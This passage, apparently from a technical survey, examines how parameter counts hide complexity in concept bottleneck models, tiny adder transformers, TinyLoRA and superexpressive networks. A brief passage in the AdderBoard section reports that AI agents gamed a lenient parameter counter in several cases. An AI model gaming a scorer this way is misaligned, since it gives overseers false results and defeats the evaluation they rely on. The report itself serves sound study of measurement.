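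Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose to compare models at the same number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero final-layer weights per class. They recommend five, which a person can easily inspect. This table gives accuracies at that limit for an untrained random layer, an established method called LF-CBM, and their own VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to check whether a concept is visible:

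| Dataset and encoder | Random layer | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

In the first two rows the limit works as intended, because random concepts do much worse than good ones. In the third row the random layer beats LF-CBM by 15 points and trails VLG-CBM by only 7, probably because of the encoder. Tapli and colleagues, who follow the same convention for CUB, describe their ResNet-18 as fine-tuned on CUB itself. The features of such an encoder already distinguish the 200 species, and five random mixtures of them per class recover most of that information. The encoder's weights also belong in the counted part, since it isn't fixed if it was trained on the task's own labels.

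Training a model with a limit on the number of weights is different from showing users only the five largest contributions to a decision. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class from models trained without a limit, between 49% and 98% of the predictions on CUB changed, depending on the method. The same deletion changed 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM, which was trained with the limit.

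The limit can also fail if the concepts are near-copies of the classes. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found this in VLG-CBM, which saves labour by looking for each concept only in photos of the classes to which a language model has assigned it. Learning a concept whose positive examples all come from one species is almost the same as learning the species. On CUB, VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network with only one or two concepts per prediction, even when the concepts were random words. When De Santis and colleagues annotated every concept across all photos, accuracy with five concepts per prediction was 69.12%, against 76.67% for the unrestricted network. Part of VLG-CBM's lead in the table above may therefore come from how it labels concepts.

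Instead of counting nonzero weights, De Santis and colleagues multiply every score by its weight for each image and class, then count how many of the largest products are needed to cover 95% of the total. This lets a class draw on many concepts across its images while each decision uses few. They acknowledge that it doesn't eliminate leakage, since random words still do far better than chance, and that concept prediction "remains a black-box" however readable the final layer is.

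Wang and Paschke limit the concepts through the model's structure. Their hierarchical version is a decision tree in which each branching point uses its own small set of concepts. It might first separate animals from vehicles, then cats from dogs. In the flat version, a photo of a cat activated "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which are on another branch in the tree. The table compares accuracy with random and real concepts, at the same total number of concepts. The flat model with real concepts is LaBo, an established method.

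| Dataset | Flat, random | Flat, real | Tree, random | Tree, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 76.46% | 91.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 62.00% | 72.29% |
| CUB | 52.23% | 65.13% | 47.08% | 65.68% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.78% | 69.86% | 64.89% | 70.79% |

On CIFAR-10, real concepts score less than two points higher than random ones in the flat model and 15 points higher in the tree, which also uses about 7 concepts per class instead of 57. The tree's gap is smaller on TinyImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes, where random concepts come within six points of real ones. Some of the tree's benefit probably comes from using fewer concepts at a time. When each branching point received as many random concepts as the whole flat model, the tree's accuracy closely followed the flat model's. The tree is also another source of complexity to count, because Wang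 and Paschke build it by clustering the encoder's average features for each class.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Language models provide an extreme case of a small trained part on a large frozen one. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7.6 billion parameters. They trained 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, and the model then solved 91% of the school-level maths word problems in GSM8K.

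Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each selected weight matrix W of the frozen model as follows:

W′ = W + U · Σ · (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) · Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard factorisation of W and describe the directions in which W acts most strongly. The P's are small, fixed random matrices. Training sets only the v's, which many weight matrices share. With 13 trained numbers, training on worked solutions reached 83%, and reinforcement learning did much better.

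How much the 13 numbers add is less clear than the headline suggests. The paper's text gives the untrained model a score of 76% on GSM8K, but its results table gives 88.2%, so the gain is either 15 points or about 3. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Across six benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion, so the 13 achieved about two thirds of the gain from training all of them. This comparison is approximate because the 40.3% and 55.2% averages come from another group's experiments.

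The number 13 measures how much training had to add to an existing model. This matters for storage, because a server can keep one base model in memory along with a great many 26-byte adapters. It also matters for generalisation. With 208 bits and GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, the earlier bound for compressed models limits the error on new problems to about 10 percentage points above the training error. But the bound requires that the base model wasn't trained on those problems, and Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen models may have been pretrained on similar examples.

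The number of trained parameters is a poor measure of how hard the system is to understand. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model may already contain the knowledge needed for the task, and that training changes only the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. Their results fit this explanation. Larger base models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, and the smallest updates helped only the larger models. So in these experiments, a larger base model, which the count leaves out, made it possible to train fewer parameters. The 13 trained parameters can't be interpreted on their own either, because each one scales a random mixture of directions in many matrices at once.

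### What inspection and correction can establish

Building on frozen features has advantages. One encoder can serve hundreds of tasks, so its users share the work of training it and finding its faults. If people came to understand the encoder well, they might be justified in leaving it out of each model's complexity count. The final layer can also be inspected. In the CIFAR-10 system, a reader can see which concepts affect the total for "cat", whether each counts for or against it, and how much the total would change if a concept's score were different. A user can also overrule a score, for instance by telling the model that the beak is straight, and get a new prediction.

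Espinosa Zarlenga extends this defence to leakage. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that has no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless some other information gets through. Some leakage may therefore be necessary for good accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be benign if designers also train the model to predict well when a user has supplied the true value of every concept. That standard is reasonable for a tool that an expert corrects as they work, but weaker for an auditor, who wants the listed concepts to account for the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks.

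Reading the final layer cannot show whether a score measures the concept it is named after, but correcting the scores can provide evidence. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on certain body parts, so the true concepts were known. An ordinary network identified 88% of the robots. A concept model that had learned exactly the relevant concepts identified 84.5%, and 92.0% after a user corrected all its uncertain scores. When its concept list lacked some foot shapes that appeared only in the test pictures, correction raised its accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below the ordinary network.

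When a vision-language model had labelled the concepts, correcting the standard concept model's predictions to their true values lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own concept scores to yes or no and passed them to its classifier. Rounding changed none of the answers, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the classifier must have relied on the exact scores. The rounding test needs neither true concept labels nor retraining, which makes it one of the easiest checks for leakage.

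Changing the final layer by hand can make a model less accurate, even when the change seems sensible. One of the robot concepts was whether the robot has knees, which the model detected no better than chance. Its fitted weight counted knees against one type of robot. Since both types can have knees, a reviewer might reasonably forbid this. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed that rule, which set the weight to zero, and accuracy before any corrections rose. But knees really were evidence against that type, so correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 points instead of about 8, and the original model ended up more accurate.

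## Checking hand-designed operations

A designer who understands a task can build part of the solution into the model as a fixed operation. Unlike a frozen encoder, this operation isn't learned from data. It may be just one multiplication or one well-chosen constant, so it is usually easy to understand once found. But a parameter count can miss it, because these counts generally cover only stored weights and the operation may be in the surrounding code.

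Addition is convenient for studying this because its algorithm is well known. By February 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos had set up AdderBoard, a contest for the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random sums. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads a sequence of tokens, which here are mostly single digits. It uses an operation called attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from the positions before it.

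The contest grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos gave two coding agents the same prompt. Anthropic's Claude Code built an adder with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex built one with 1,644. Other people soon built much smaller adders. On 16 April 2026, the smallest trained entry on the leaderboard had 62 parameters, and the smallest hand-coded entry, whose author had worked out the weights instead of training them, had 10. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a transformer with 5 parameters that solved all 10,010 problems in the contest's checking program. An AI agent had designed it in eight minutes for $1.05. Ganesan gives the previous record as 10 parameters under a strict count, or 6 under a disputed one.

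The count has therefore fallen by a factor of about 1,200 in less than a year. Some of that drop is real compression, and the rest comes from entrants openly moving work into places the contest doesn't count, as its rules allow.

### One hand-coded adder, step by step

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* (Litzenberger, 2026) explains a two-layer, 36-parameter design that ranked eighth among the hand-coded entries in April.

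The first step is to align the digits. The input format pads both numbers with zeros to ten digits and puts a start token before the first number and the plus sign before the second. These two markers are therefore 11 positions apart, and the third digit after one has the same place value as the third digit after the other. This alignment uses no parameters because it is part of the tokenisation (the rule that turns text into tokens).

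Next, each digit needs its power of ten. The design uses ALiBi, a position scheme that lowers an attention score by a fixed slope for every position of distance. Attention turns scores into weights by exponentiating them. With a slope of ln 10, about 2.303, a token d positions back gets a weight proportional to

e^(−d · ln 10) = 10^(−d)

The weight on a marker thus falls tenfold with every step away from it, just as place values do from left to right. The model multiplies each digit by this weight. The slope is exactly the number that decimal addition requires, but the contest doesn't count it because it is a setting of a fixed position encoding. Litzenberger concedes that it arguably should count.

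Standard attention would disrupt the pattern because it rescales the weights at each position to add up to one. Litzenberger replaces it with softmax1, a variant that adds 1 to the denominator, and lowers the scores by 30. This keeps the denominator very close to 1 and the weights close to exact powers of ten. Changing the formula does not increase the count.

Carrying needs no separate step because the second layer averages all the scaled digits so far, which lets it work with whole numbers instead of columns. For 57 + 68, it combines 50, 7, 60 and 8 to make 125, which already includes the carry. (Attention can produce an average but not a sum, so the design shrinks whatever it compares with the average by the same factor.) This method needs high precision, since one internal value has to hold the entire sum, up to 11 digits long. An ordinary 32-bit number holds about 7 decimal digits, so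 the design uses 64-bit numbers. A 64-bit parameter counts as one parameter, just as a 32-bit one does. In *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers* (2026), a discussion thread that ks2048 started, Litzenberger says the 36-parameter version is impossible without 64-bit numbers.

Finally, the model chooses the output digit. It subtracts the digits it has already written from the answer, then compares the remainder with (c + 0.5) times the current place value for each candidate digit c and picks the nearest. With 125 and a place value of 100, the candidates 0 and 1 give 50 and 150, so the model writes 1. The remainder is 25, and with a place value of 10 the candidate 2 gives exactly 25. The remainder is then 5, which is equally far from 4.5 and 5.5, so the design has to break ties upwards in the final place. The negative distances serve directly as output scores, so the usual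 output layer becomes an identity matrix, which copies its input and again adds nothing to the model's size.

### From 95 parameters to about 12

Litzenberger gives several totals for essentially this one design, and the published code, *TinyAdder*, gives another. The totals for 22 and 12 are estimates.

| Total | What is different | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Counts every nonzero entry in the weight matrices | Starting point |
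| 36 | Identity matrices are free, and one value copied to many places counts once | Recount |
| 28 | The candidate digits reuse the digit values from the input | Design |
| About 22 | A rotary position encoding takes over from weights that pick out tokens | Design |
| About 12 | The input embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, are free | Recount |
| 9 | Equal values count once everywhere, and a library function generates 0, 1, 2, … for free | Mostly recount |

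The total falls by 83, from 95 to 12. Changes in counting convention account for 69 of that and changes to the design for 14. The 95 also depends on a convention, because it omits zeros. The embedding matrix alone has 70 entries (14 rows by 5 columns). ks2048 pointed out in the thread that all of them could be called parameters, and Litzenberger replied that most are zero and that a sparse matrix with 14 values would work equally well.

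Some of these conventions are easier to defend than others if the aim is to understand the model. A reader can skip zeros and easily follow the copying of a value, so 36 may be a fairer count than 95. Leaving out the embeddings is harder to justify, because they store each digit's value. Counting equal values once is reasonable for storage but helps a reader less, because the same 1 may mean "this token is a plus sign" in one matrix and "keep this number" in another. Litzenberger acknowledges that the definition of a parameter is a matter of opinion and that the 9-parameter version pushes the rules.

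Other entries rely on similar choices. The 10-parameter leader in April used a rotary position encoding with a period of 19 and tied several weights together, so that one stored number is used in several places. Ganesan's 5-parameter model uses a sinusoidal encoding with a period of 11. If the second number starts 11 positions after the first, with ten digits and one sign in between, this encoding gives digits of the same place value the same code. The contest does not count the period as a parameter, even though it solves the alignment problem.

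### Fixed parts in trained adders

In AdderBoard's trained category, a general-purpose learning algorithm has to find the weights, but designers still choose which parts of the solution to build in. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained adder with a perfect score and 57 parameters, five fewer than the best on the April board. It gives each digit a position code on a spiral. Both inputs and the answer share the same ten codes, so the attention layer receives matching codes for matching digits from the start of training. *Position Coupling* (2024) had already given digits of equal significance the same position number. With this sharing, transformers trained on sums of up to 30 digits could add numbers of up to 200 digits almost perfectly.

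Four constants define Zarechnev's spiral. An earlier, 74-parameter version learned all four, including a radius of 3.56 and a rise of 0.17 per position. The 57-parameter version fixes the radius at 3.5 and the rise at 0.15, and sets the other two constants, a starting angle and an offset, to zero. The learned values for those two were −25.3° and −2.55, but Zarechnev finds that the attention weights compensate for the difference. The exact values therefore matter little here, and the human choice of a spiral probably matters more.

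The count also leaves out six position values fixed at zero and ten weights that one layer reuses from the output layer. Together with the four spiral constants, these make 20 uncounted numbers, which would bring the total to 77. Zarechnev lists them all below the official total, much as a component ledger would.

Some of the designer's knowledge went into the training examples. Long carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev added many more early in training. The share of successful runs rose from about one in ten to three out of three. This change needs no row in the ledger because a reader of the finished model never has to deal with it.

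Comparisons between parameter counts also depend on these conventions. Zarechnev compared the trained adder's 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 in hand-coded adders and concluded that learning the solution takes about 1.43 times as many parameters as coding it by hand. By April the smallest hand-coded adder had 10 parameters, which raised the ratio to nearly six, although learning had not become any harder.

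Designers can add exact operations to full-size language models too. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, November 2026) describes small modules that Claude Code wrote directly as weights and attached to frozen open models. One module, a calculator, raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. Nine modules together raised the score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 41% to 55% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A budget on trained parameters would not count the calculator, but it is easier to check than most learned weights because it performs one specific computation that a person can read and test.

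### What the contest's rules catch

AdderBoard's rules are mainly meant to stop ordinary program code from doing the addition. A model must contain self-attention and write its answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in as input. Its forward pass, the calculation from input to output scores, may not loop over digits or keep a carry variable. Papailiopoulos sums up the rules with the test that the same inference code should work for a different task when different weights are loaded.

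The test works well against code that pairs up digits or passes a carry from one step to the next, because changing the weights wouldn't make such a program sort letters. It is much weaker against constants inside the architecture. Litzenberger's slope of ln 10 stays when the weights change, but the model still runs, so the design passes even though its first layer suits few tasks other than those in which importance falls tenfold from one position to the next. The rule also doesn't specify the other task, and subtraction of 10-digit numbers would be easy to accommodate.

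An auditor could make the test stricter by naming the other tasks in advance and choosing them to vary one assumption at a time. Addition in base 8 would probably expose the slope, because place values would have to fall eightfold from one digit to the next. Addition of 12-digit numbers would expose a period of 11. Trained models can have such limits too. According to a comment in the discussion thread, a trained adder with 311 parameters answered 12345678900 + 1 with 96913456789.

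A more direct check is to change each uncounted constant slightly and measure accuracy, first with the weights as they are and then after retraining. If accuracy falls and retraining restores it, as Zarechnev's spiral suggests it often will, the particular value held little information. If retraining doesn't help, the constant is part of the solution and should be counted, along with its precision. For hand-coded models, someone has to redo the derivation instead, which is slower but usually makes the constant's role obvious.

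The investment firm Paradigm's version of the challenge closes some of the gaps. According to its *About the Addition Competition*, the official count includes trained weights, frozen parameters and nearly all other stored arrays. Frozen position values therefore count if the model stores them, though tied weights still count only once. The organisers' program also runs the generation loop, so entrants can't hide arithmetic there. But a constant typed into a formula, such as the 11 in 2π/11, is neither a parameter nor a stored array. Entrants also write the function that turns the two integers into tokens. The published checks require its output to be short and consistent but, as worded, would not stop it from interleaving matching digits or even doing part of the sum. A byte budget covering both code and weights would at least count the typed constants and the code for this function.

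Requiring self-attention affects the parameter totals as much as any counting rule. Ziming Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, estimates that a recurrent network, which carries a small state from one step to the next, could add with fewer than 10 parameters, because one unit could hold the digit and another the carry. Liu also estimates that a convolution (a fixed weighted sum over neighbouring positions) with weights 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would fail only on three carries in a row, reaching 99.5% accuracy and passing the 99% bar. That figure seems to be the share of correct digits. An error occurs only when a column that produces a carry is followed by two columns that each add up to 9. About 3.5% of random 10-digit sums contain that pattern, so accuracy on whole sums would be closer to 96.5%. The network Liu trained needed 181 parameters, partly because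 weights in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100 are hard to learn.

Programs that count parameters can also have loopholes. In the session after the 5-parameter result, Ganesan's agents gamed the parameter counter. This was one of four cases in the project where agents exploited a lenient scorer, usually within one iteration.

### Unfolding

Kohler and colleagues compared small game-playing policies by run time and size in bytes, so they didn't have to decide what a parameter is. They first "unfolded" each policy, which means they rewrote it as plain Python with every operation in sequence and no library calls that hide arithmetic.

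The folded version of the nine-number MountainCar policy loads an object from a file and calls its "predict" function. A reader sees one line and learns nothing about the decision. The unfolded version shows how position p and velocity v enter the total for each action:

- Push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- No push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5, with the car moving right at v = 0.03, the totals are about −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the totals are about 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so the policy pushes left. The policy pushes whichever way the car is already moving, which is how you rock a car out of a dip, but a reader could not have worked this out from the folded version.

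To test whether unfolding makes a difference, Kohler and colleagues measured policies for simple control tasks both folded and unfolded, on the same processors and over 100 episodes each. The policies came from 15 classes, including decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes and neural networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units. Folded policies of the same type almost always scored alike, however many parameters they had, probably because calling the library takes far longer than the arithmetic in such small models. If the folded scores reflected interpretability, a tree with 128 nodes would be as easy to follow as one with 4, which contradicts earlier studies with human users.

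After unfolding, the trees and neural networks differed in simplicity. Measured by run time, trees were simpler than neural networks, in line with those user studies. Measured by size, a neural network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because a tree's program contains every branch even though each decision follows only one. Neural networks with worse scores also took longer to verify formally, which means proving that they never choose certain actions in certain situations.

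The same idea would settle much of the argument about adders. Litzenberger's totals of 95 and 36 are two counts of the same weights, which unfold into the same program, while going from 36 to 28 would change the program. Multiplications by zero disappear and identity matrices become plain copies, as Litzenberger thinks they should. A tied weight appears wherever the model uses it, and the slope of ln 10 appears as a number in the code whether or not anyone calls it a parameter. The program would also show how much calculation the model does, which the small parameter count doesn't measure. To produce the final digit, the model scales and combines 33 tokens and then compares ten candidates, which takes a few hundred operations by a rough estimate. Working out the whole sum on paper, column by column, takes about 20 single-digit additions.

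The method has limits, some of which Kohler and colleagues point out. If a policy contains a loop whose length depends on the situation, its unfolded program is longer at some steps than at others, so it has no single size. The experiments did not include sparse policies, in which many weights are zero. Run time depends on the processor and the version of the programming language, so only measurements from the same machine are comparable. The evidence that the two measures track human understanding is indirect, because it comes from agreement with older user studies and from verification times rather than from new tests on people.

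The results also depend heavily on the policy's input. When Kohler and colleagues tried to predict the scores of good policies from features of the task, the number of input values was by far the most important predictor of run time. Condensing the input beforehand, for example with an object extractor, will therefore make a policy look simpler.

Unfolding must also stop at some set of basic operations. Python treats multiplication as a single operation, and a call to a sine or exponential function takes up no more room than an addition. This hardly matters for the MountainCar policy, but it matters a great deal if a designer may choose the functions, because mathematicians have proved that certain special functions make counts of parameters or units meaningless.

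## Special activation functions and unlimited precision

Parameter and neuron counts ignore how many digits each parameter has and which function each neuron applies. They still measure complexity reasonably well when numbers have ordinary precision and the functions are a few familiar ones. If designers can choose precision and functions freely, a single parameter or neuron is enough to reproduce any dataset. Nobody uses such models in practice, but milder versions of the effect occur in real ones.

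### One parameter for any dataset

Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a formula that fits any list of values with a single adjustable number, α. It builds on an observation that Steven Piantadosi published in 2018:

f(x) = sin²( 2^(xτ) · arcsin √α )

Here x = 0, 1, 2, … is a position in the list, and τ is the number of bits kept for each value. By choosing α, Boué makes the formula produce outlines of animals, a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and small colour pictures of ships and frogs.

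The trigonometry obscures a simple method for packing several values into one number. The method scales the values to lie between 0 and 1, writes each in binary with τ bits, and joins the bits end to end after the binary point. To recover the values, it reads the first τ bits, multiplies the number by 2^τ and drops the whole part, which moves the next value to the front.

With two bits each, the values 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 are .11, .01 and .10 in binary. Joined together, they make .110110, which is 0.84375 in decimal. Its first two bits give 0.75. Multiplying by four gives 3.375, and dropping the 3 leaves 0.375, or .0110 in binary, whose first two bits give 0.25. Multiplying by four again gives 1.5, and dropping the 1 leaves the last value, 0.5.

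Dropping the whole part causes sudden jumps. Boué avoids them by passing the number through a squared sine wave, which repeats, so the whole part no longer matters. This makes the formula smooth but the error limit about six times larger. With eight bits per value, the limit rises from 0.004 to 0.025.

Boué's worked example stores 50 random values at eight bits each, so α needs 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits. A plain list of the rounded values would also take 400 bits. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number keeps 53 significant bits, enough for six such values. Boué therefore has to use an arbitrary-precision software library, which a parameter count also omits.

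The formula stores the data without learning any patterns in it. Boué encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in a single parameter with 760 significant bits. The formula reproduced all 95 values, but from day 96 its predictions were random numbers within the same range. It would still have met a one-parameter limit intended to make models generalise.

### A sine wave that fits any labels

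The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points for which the family can produce every possible combination of labels. The rule "positive if x is above t" can label one point either way, but it can never label the lower of two points positive and the upper one negative, so its VC dimension is 1. For linear classifiers with a threshold, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, which is one reason people came to treat parameter counts as a measure of flexibility.

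The rule "positive if sin(θx) is above zero" also has one parameter, θ, but its VC dimension is infinite. To see why, take the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/2ⁿ, and set

θ = π · (1 + 2c₁ + 4c₂ + … + 2ⁿcₙ)

where cᵢ is 1 if the point 1/2ⁱ should be negative and 0 if it should be positive. To label 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as positive, negative and positive, only c₂ is 1, so θ = 5π. The three sines are then sin(2.5π) = 1, sin(1.25π) ≈ −0.71 and sin(0.625π) ≈ 0.92, as required.

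The method works for any n. At the point 1/2ⁱ, the terms after cᵢ add whole turns of the wave, so they don't affect the sign. The cᵢ term adds half a turn, which flips the sign. The terms before it add up to less than half a turn, which is too little to flip the sign again.

In binary, θ/π is the list of labels in reverse order followed by a 1, so n labels take n bits. If a computer stores θ in 32 bits, there are only 2³² different classifiers, too few to produce all 2³³ labellings of 33 points. More generally, a model with W parameters of b bits each has a VC dimension of at most W × b. How close a model can get to this limit depends on the function it uses. With a 32-bit parameter, the threshold rule still has a VC dimension of 1, while the sine rule can come close to 32.

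### One neuron for any function

An ordinary neuron with one input x computes σ(wx + b), where w is a weight, b is a bias and σ is the activation function. If the designer can invent σ, one neuron can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1.

The construction uses polynomials whose coefficients are fractions. These can be numbered p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and for any continuous function, the list contains a polynomial as close to it as desired. The activation function σ follows p₁ between 2 and 3, p₂ between 4 and 5, and pᵢ between 2i and 2i + 1, with straight lines filling the gaps. With w = 1 and b = 2i, the neuron reproduces pᵢ for inputs from 0 to 1. For other input ranges, w rescales the input.

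The activation function in effect contains every continuous function, and the bias selects which one to use. The bias can be very large. For example, functions that equal 0 or 1 at each of 20 evenly spaced points can form 2²⁰ patterns, about a million. No polynomial can be within 0.4 of two different patterns, so the activation function needs a separate interval for each, and some biases must exceed two million. With N points, the bias needs at least N bits, as θ did.

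The method extends to several inputs through a 1957 theorem. Andrey Kolmogorov proved that any continuous function of d inputs is a sum of 2d + 1 terms, each of which applies a one-input function to a sum of one-input functions. Replacing each of these one-input functions with a library neuron gives a network of fixed size. For two inputs, the network has 10 neurons in the first layer and 5 in the second.

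### Networks that stay the same size

Requiring a well-behaved activation function doesn't exclude such tricks, as a theorem that Maiorov and Pinkus published in 1999 shows. Their activation function is smooth, always increasing and S-shaped, running from 0 to 1 like the standard sigmoid. A network that uses it can approximate any continuous function of d inputs with 6d + 3 units in its second layer, each fed by 3d units in the first. The proof again joins a list of functions into one curve, and nobody has found a simple formula for that curve.

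Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, showed that ordinary functions can do the same. Yarotsky calls a set of activation functions superexpressive if a network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy through changes to its weights alone. Sine and arcsine together have this property. For one input, the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Applying arcsine to a sine gives a zigzag wave, and adding a straight line to the zigzag gives a staircase. The network uses the staircase to find which of N small intervals the input is in.
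2. It computes the sine of w times the interval's number. The designer chooses w so that these N sines are unrelated, meaning that no combination of them with fractions as coefficients equals zero, unless all the coefficients are zero.
3. It multiplies the sine by a number s and applies the zigzag wave again. As s increases, the outputs for the N intervals eventually come close to every possible combination of values, so some s makes all N nearly right at once.

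The number s stores the whole function. By a rough estimate, matching the function on 50 intervals to eight bits each requires searching values of s up to 2⁴⁰⁰, so s needs about 400 bits, like Boué's α. Yarotsky writes that "a huge approximation complexity is hidden" in the choice of weights, and that finding s is infeasible in practice even for fairly small N.

Yarotsky also proved that most activation functions in practical use, including ReLU, tanh, the standard sigmoid, the Gaussian and the step function, are not superexpressive. A network with a fixed architecture built from these functions can cross zero only a limited number of times, whatever its weights, so it can't approximate a target function that crosses more often. Earlier researchers had used the same mathematics to bound the VC dimension of networks. For standard activation functions, the number of neurons therefore limits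 what a network can represent, even with unlimited precision.

Shen, Yang and Zhang later gave exact network sizes. They designed a single activation function that is a zigzag wave for positive inputs and the curve x/(1 − x) for negative ones. With this function, networks with 11 layers and a width of 36d(2d + 1) can approximate any continuous function of d inputs. The width is 108 for one input and 7,560 for ten.

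Li, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy*, proved that fixed-size networks with this function can match both the values and the slopes of sufficiently smooth targets. Their general construction needs a width of 64 for one input and more than 600 million for ten, but the network's size does not depend on the accuracy in either case. They also built an infinitely smooth activation function that can match derivatives of any chosen order, so allowing only smooth activation functions would not close the loophole.

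### What happens to the weights as the error falls

In *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out how large the weights become. Their network has five layers and is at most four units wide for up to four inputs. Its activation functions are rounding down, ReLU, the square of ReLU and a function based on 1/x.

The network stores the target function in one whole number, K, using remainders. The designer divides the input range into cells and rounds the function's value in each cell to one of several levels. The designer also gives each cell its own divisor, chosen so that no two divisors share a factor greater than 1. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that some K, when divided by each cell's divisor, leaves that cell's level as the remainder.

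Suppose three cells have divisors 5, 7 and 9, and the levels to store are 2, 4 and 1. K = 172 works because dividing it by 5, 7 and 9 leaves remainders of 2, 4 and 1. To evaluate the function, the network finds the cell, computes its divisor, divides K by it to get the level as the remainder, and converts the level back into a value.

The formula that Fan and colleagues give limits how long K can be. For a function of one input that stays between −1 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1, it works out like this:

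| Permitted error | Cells | Levels | Upper limit on the length of K | Bits needed to list the levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 | About 1,390 | About 106 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 400 | About 252,000 | About 1,730 |

Both rows use ten units, but the limit on K grows 180-fold. With D inputs and a permitted error of ε, the limit is on the order of ε^(−2D) · log(1/ε) bits, so halving the error makes it at least four times as large for one input and 64 times as large for three. The limit is lower for smoother functions. The method is wasteful, as the last column shows, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may contain redundancy. But any encoding will need nearly as many bits as the last column gives, or more, for some lists of levels.

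Limiting the size of the weights doesn't solve the problem, because a small number can have as many digits as a large one. In *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions*, Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei (2026) prove that for each continuous function on the interval from −1 to 1, a recurrent ReLU network with at most 5,320 hidden units comes as close as desired if it runs long enough. No weight exceeds 5 · (1 + M), where M is the largest absolute value the function takes. This doesn't contradict Yarotsky's negative result, because running a recurrent network for longer is like adding layers. But the weights still need unlimited precision. If every weight had a fixed number of digits, only finitely many such networks would exist, too few to cover all continuous functions.

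*NeuronSeek* (Pei, Liao and colleagues, 2025) keeps both the number and the size of the parameters fixed by applying one block of the network repeatedly. From a suitable starting point, the repeated steps eventually pass close to every possible target, and the number of repeats determines which one the network returns. Pei and colleagues say this uses much less memory than methods whose parameters grow. But the number of repeats still has to be specified. Fifty values of eight bits each can form 2⁴⁰⁰ different lists, so with a fixed starting point the repeat count must sometimes reach at least about 2⁴⁰⁰, which takes about 400 bits to write down.

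### A fixed network with the function in its input

In *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (2025), Bournez, Cohen and Wurm proved that one ReLU network with fixed weights can approximate every continuous function of a given number of variables. The function is encoded in a number rather than in the weights, and the network takes that number as input along with the point x and the permitted error. The network runs repeatedly on its own output, and after enough rounds part of that output is close to the function's value at x. For functions made of flat pieces with fractional coefficients, a network at most 12 units wide is enough.

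To encode a function of this kind, the designer writes its description as a string of symbols and converts the string to a number. For other continuous functions, the encoding joins descriptions of increasingly accurate approximations, so the number may have infinitely many digits. The network works like a general-purpose computer that reads a program and runs it. Researchers had known since the 1990s that neural networks can simulate computers, but those results required specially encoded inputs. Bournez and colleagues had to make the network accept any real number x directly, which is hard because a ReLU network is continuous and a number's digits can change abruptly when the number changes slightly.

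Under a size budget, this network would get the same score for every function, from a straight line to a detailed coastline. Its parameters don't change between tasks, so the count of trained parameters would be zero. The proof is purely theoretical, but something similar happens in language models, where a long fixed instruction before each question can specify much of the task without changing any weights.

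An auditor can find such content by comparing the inputs for different cases. Whatever stays the same belongs to the model, and the ledger should list its full length. In the theorem's network, only x changes from case to case, so the encoding is part of the model. If someone claims that a constant input is only a setting, the auditor can replace it with another of the same length and see how much the answers change.

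### Counting in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are practical networks related to these constructions. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies its input by one weight and each neuron applies a fixed activation function. In a KAN, as Pei and colleagues describe it, each connection applies its own learned function of one variable, and each node adds up its inputs. Kolmogorov's theorem inspired KANs, and people often present them as interpretable because a reader can plot the function on each connection.

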